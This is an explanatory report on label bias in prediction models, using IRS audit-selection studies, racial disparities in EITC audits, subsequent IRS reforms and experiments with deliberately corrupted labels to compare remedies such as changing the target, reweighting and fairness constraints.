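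These facts about underreporting come from about 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014, which the IRS chose at random and checked almost line by line. Random selection avoids the selective labels problem, although even these audits miss some evasion by the rich.

Black and colleagues trained one set of models to predict whether a person had underreported their tax by more than $200, and another to predict the underreported amount in dollars. For each model, they selected the 0.644% of returns with the highest scores for audit, about 1.1 million a year. The constraints applied to ten income groups of equal size. Most of the models in the table are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The simple model in the first row resembles the IRS's historical approach.

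| What the model predicts | Unpaid tax found | Audits finding no significant error | Cost to the IRS | Overlap with a perfect forecast of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax is underreported (simple model) | $6.1 billion | 13% | $0.21 billion | 9% |
| Whether tax is underreported (random forest) | $3.1 billion | 4% | $0.08 billion | 0% |
| The same, with demographic parity | $2.8 billion | 8% | $0.07 billion | 8% |
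| The same, with equal opportunity | $0.7 billion | 12% | $0.15 billion | 4% |
| The same, with equalized odds | $0.5 billion | 14% | $0.15 billion | 4% |
| How much tax is underreported (random forest) | $10.2 billion | 23% | $0.50 billion | 23% |

Changing the random forest's label from yes-or-no to a dollar amount more than tripled the tax found in the audits it selected. With the yes-or-no label, the forest selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes, whereas with the dollar label the audit rate rose almost steadily with income.

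Suppose one person has a 95% chance of owing an extra $1,000 and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts whether people underpay ranks the first person higher for audit, while one that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because their expected underpayment is $8,000 rather than $950. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting by high earners is harder to predict, so a yes-or-no label favours auditing people with lower incomes even if they owe less.

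Nearly a quarter of the audits selected using the new label found no significant error, compared with 4% for the yes-or-no forest. An agency that mainly wanted to avoid auditing people who had paid correctly might reasonably keep the old target.

### Why the constraints did badly

The constraints cost a lot of revenue and did not equalise the rates they were meant to equalise. The engineers imposed them on the model's predictions for all taxpayers, but the IRS can audit only the highest-ranked. The model with the equal opportunity constraint had nearly the same true positive rate in every income group across all the training data, but the rates differed among the returns it selected for audit. The model with demographic parity selected virtually nobody in the top four income groups.

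The researchers trained the constrained models on smaller samples, but this explains little of the lost revenue, because an unconstrained forest trained on a sample of the same size yielded $3.2 billion. They also set a separate threshold for each income group after training. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, this left the audits unchanged, because new thresholds mostly affect borderline cases and the people at the top of the ranking stayed there.

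Black and colleagues found that it worked better to constrain the final selection, requiring that the audit rate never fall as income rises. This reduced the tax found by only about $50 million. But the model met the requirement by auditing every income group from the fourth up at the same rate, so it still selected too few rich taxpayers, and the dollar label did better without any constraint.

### When audits have different costs

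The dollar label's advantage depends on the budget. Audits selected by the model trained on that label cost about six times as much as those selected by the yes-or-no forest, because more of them are of high earners. The IRS often examines high earners in person but checks many low-income returns by mail. The researchers estimate that an audit in the top income group can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

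They repeated the comparison with a budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits. When audits followed each model's ranking until the money ran out, those chosen by the yes-or-no forest found $3.7 billion and those chosen by the dollar forest found $2.2 billion. When both models instead ranked people by predicted value per dollar of audit cost, the dollar forest did better, with $21.1 billion against $19.0 billion, but almost all the audits then fell on people with low incomes. An agency that adopts the dollar label to treat poorer taxpayers more fairly may therefore need a larger budget.

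Other evidence makes this conflict look less severe. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. They used detailed internal accounts, while Black and colleagues counted only examiners' time and pay. The two teams also asked different questions, since the cheap audits that a model picks as most promising can bring in far more than the average audit of a low-income person.

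### Racial gaps in tax audits

A second study, by some of the same researchers, examined race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

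Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. According to Fortune (2024), Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but received 43% of EITC audits. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in the amount underreported do not explain the disparity.

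Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate different targets. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants targets people who claim too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The alternative is to target all underreported tax, including tax on hidden business income. The table shows the results when the number of EITC claimants audited stays the same.

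| Basis for choosing audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of target reverses the racial gap in audits. The EITC claimants who underreport the most tax tend to be self-employed people who hide much of their business income, and they are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns more often appear to break the rules about which children a person can claim, so targeting only credits selects more Black claimants. Targeting all underreporting would also detect more unpaid tax, although each audit would cost more.

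Prediction errors also widen the racial gap under either target, compared with using the true outcomes. With the new target, Black claimants would therefore be audited less often than their actual underreporting warrants, while with the old target they are audited more often than it warrants.

There is a reason to use each target. The federal government treats overpayment of these credits as a high priority, so the IRS has a reason to look for it. But if the IRS targets these overpayments, people who owe the same amount face different chances of an audit depending on how they came to owe it.

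### What the IRS has changed

The IRS responded to a draft of Elzayn and colleagues' study before *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2025. In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote that he was deeply concerned by the findings. By September, the IRS (2023) had told Congress about a first round of changes to how it selected EITC claims. In a letter the Treasury Department (2024) later published, a subcommittee on audit disparities explained that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns and now picked the most productive ones as the stream changed.

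The largest documented change was in the number of audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a review of the reforms by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the division responsible for most of these audits started 86,521 of them in 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. Cutting audits spares many Black taxpayers an audit, but does not itself change the target. Halving the audit rates, 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for other claimants, would still leave Black claimants almost three times as likely to be audited.

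The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and began a pilot that selects EITC claimants for audits of their business expenses. The pilot follows up on the finding by Elzayn and colleagues that auditing more complex returns could raise more money with a smaller racial gap. The agency also worked on filling in parents' Social Security numbers missing from its records. Numbers were missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm that a child qualified and probably raised Black taxpayers' audit rate. Filling in the numbers helped, but more for mothers than for fathers.

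In May 2025 TIGTA had no results showing whether the racial gap had narrowed, and it criticised the IRS for not setting measurable goals. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

### Experiments with deliberate label errors

Researchers also compare remedies by adding errors to labels that are correct, or that they treat as correct. They then train models on the corrupted labels and score them on the clean ones.

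Favier and colleagues compared four remedies with an ordinary random forest, using artificial data in which two groups had favourable outcomes at the same rate. They added label errors in one series of tests and left people out of the data in another, gradually increasing the amount of bias. They repeated the experiment ten times.

Adversarial debiasing was the most accurate remedy for label errors. It trains a model to make predictions from which a second model cannot easily determine each person's group. It brought the groups' selection rates close together when the labels were wrong, but it created a disparity when people were missing from the data. Reweighing did not correct the label errors. A method that learns a new representation of the inputs was inaccurate with both kinds of bias. Another method, which adjusts each input separately to make the groups look alike, performed well,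 but the researchers had generated the inputs in a way that suited it.

Because the groups had equal outcome rates, the experiment also favoured methods that aim for equal selection. It therefore gives little guidance for a case like the 2019 health-care algorithm, where the groups' needs differed.

Such tests need to score models on the clean label. Favier and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues, in which an ordinary model's performance on the corrupted labels first fell as the bias grew and then rose again. With extreme bias, a person's group almost determines the label, so the label becomes easy to predict. At that point, a developer who had only the corrupted labels would see performance improve as the bias increased.

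Ceccon and colleagues used seven real datasets, including the income and employment data discussed earlier. Five were tables of records and two were sets of medical images. They changed up to 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, but left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how far the disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell below the other group's, in percentage points.

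| Prediction and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | 100% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays, women and men | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| High income, women and men | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, dark and light skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| No reoffending, Black and White defendants | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, other ethnic groups and White people | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

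The first column shows what a developer could achieve by replacing the corrupted labels with the original ones. For chest X-rays, this would reduce the gap from 40 points to 1. However, the original labels may be wrong, especially in the reoffending data.

Adding more people from the disadvantaged group did not make up for bad labels. Ceccon and colleagues corrupted 20% of the group's positive labels. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the whole group out of training then produced a slightly smaller average gap than including it. Most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs, but they give no reason to collect more examples with the same flawed label.

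The researchers tested only one remedy, which was removing inputs that reveal the group. Removing the single most revealing input greatly reduced the gap between married and unmarried people in the income data, but barely changed the ethnic gap in the employment data.

Ceccon and colleagues also proposed a warning sign that needs no clean labels, based on whether a model separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group. In nearly every dataset, it rose as they corrupted more labels. But it could miss the kind of bias in the health-care case, because spending can be just as predictable in a group that receives less care. They acknowledge that a real difference between groups can also look like bias in the data.

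### How the remedies compare

| | Changing the target | Reweighting | Fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A recorded outcome closer to the ideal target, for enough people to train a model | The existing labels and each person's group | The existing labels and each person's group |
| Main assumption | The new label has less error that differs between groups | The weights reverse the way the bias arose | The best model for the ideal target satisfies the constraint |
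| Use of group membership | To find the bias and check the result | In training | In training, and also in decisions if each group has its own threshold |
| Accuracy | Usually lower on the old label and higher on the intended outcome | Lower on the recorded label, and higher on the true one only if the weights are suitable | Lower on the recorded label, and higher on the true one only if the constraint is suitable |
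| If nobody can measure the ideal target | May replace one biased proxy with another | Builds in a guess about the bias | Demographic parity builds in a guess about equal selection; error-rate criteria rely on the flawed label |

A remedy may be impractical if it uses group membership. The IRS says it will not consider race when choosing audits, which rules out a separate threshold for each racial group. It can still change what its models predict, and use estimates of race afterwards to check the effect.

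The theorems in the previous section show that a constraint or a set of weights can sometimes recover the best rule without a better label. In the tax study, where the constraints had no such justification, equal opportunity and equalized odds reduced revenue by more than three-quarters, while a better target increased it. In the 2019 experiment, too, retraining on a new label gave the same number of places to people with more illness.

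### Combining a better label with other remedies

The order in which an organisation applies remedies matters. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that making a model fairer on a biased label can make it less fair on the true outcome. In the earlier example of ten candidates, a model that uses only the number of illnesses ranks people correctly by need but mispredicts each group's spending. Training a separate model for each group would correct the spending predictions, but it would rank the person in B with 7 illnesses below the person in A with 6.

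Once the label is better, a constraint can deal with some of the remaining error. Suppose a hospital switches its label from costs to diagnoses, and each of two groups has 100 patients with high need. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of these patients in group A and 60 in group B. The hospital sets its thresholds so that the programme reaches two-thirds of the diagnosed patients in each group, which is 60 in A and 40 in B. If doctors missed the others at random, the programme also reaches about two-thirds of all high-need patients in each group.

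But if the undiagnosed patients have lower scores, the programme will reach a smaller share of them, and group B, which has more of them, will still be at a disadvantage. The hospital could avoid this by using blood tests of a random sample, rather than diagnoses, to set the thresholds.

Weights can help when the better label exists only for some people. If a hospital has blood tests mostly for older patients, it can give the younger patients it did test more weight in training, so that the tested group resembles its patients as a whole.

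A constraint can also undo the benefit of a better label. If the IRS targeted total underreporting and required equal audit rates for Black and other EITC claimants, it would audit about 1.45% of each group. If it knew exactly who owed the most, it would audit 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of the others, so equal rates would move audits away from the largest underpayments.

An organisation can check a combined remedy with a second measure that has the same relationship to the true outcome in every group. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if such a measure is a consequence of the true outcome, and people with equal scores differ on it by group, they must also differ by group on the true outcome. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can hide a real gap.
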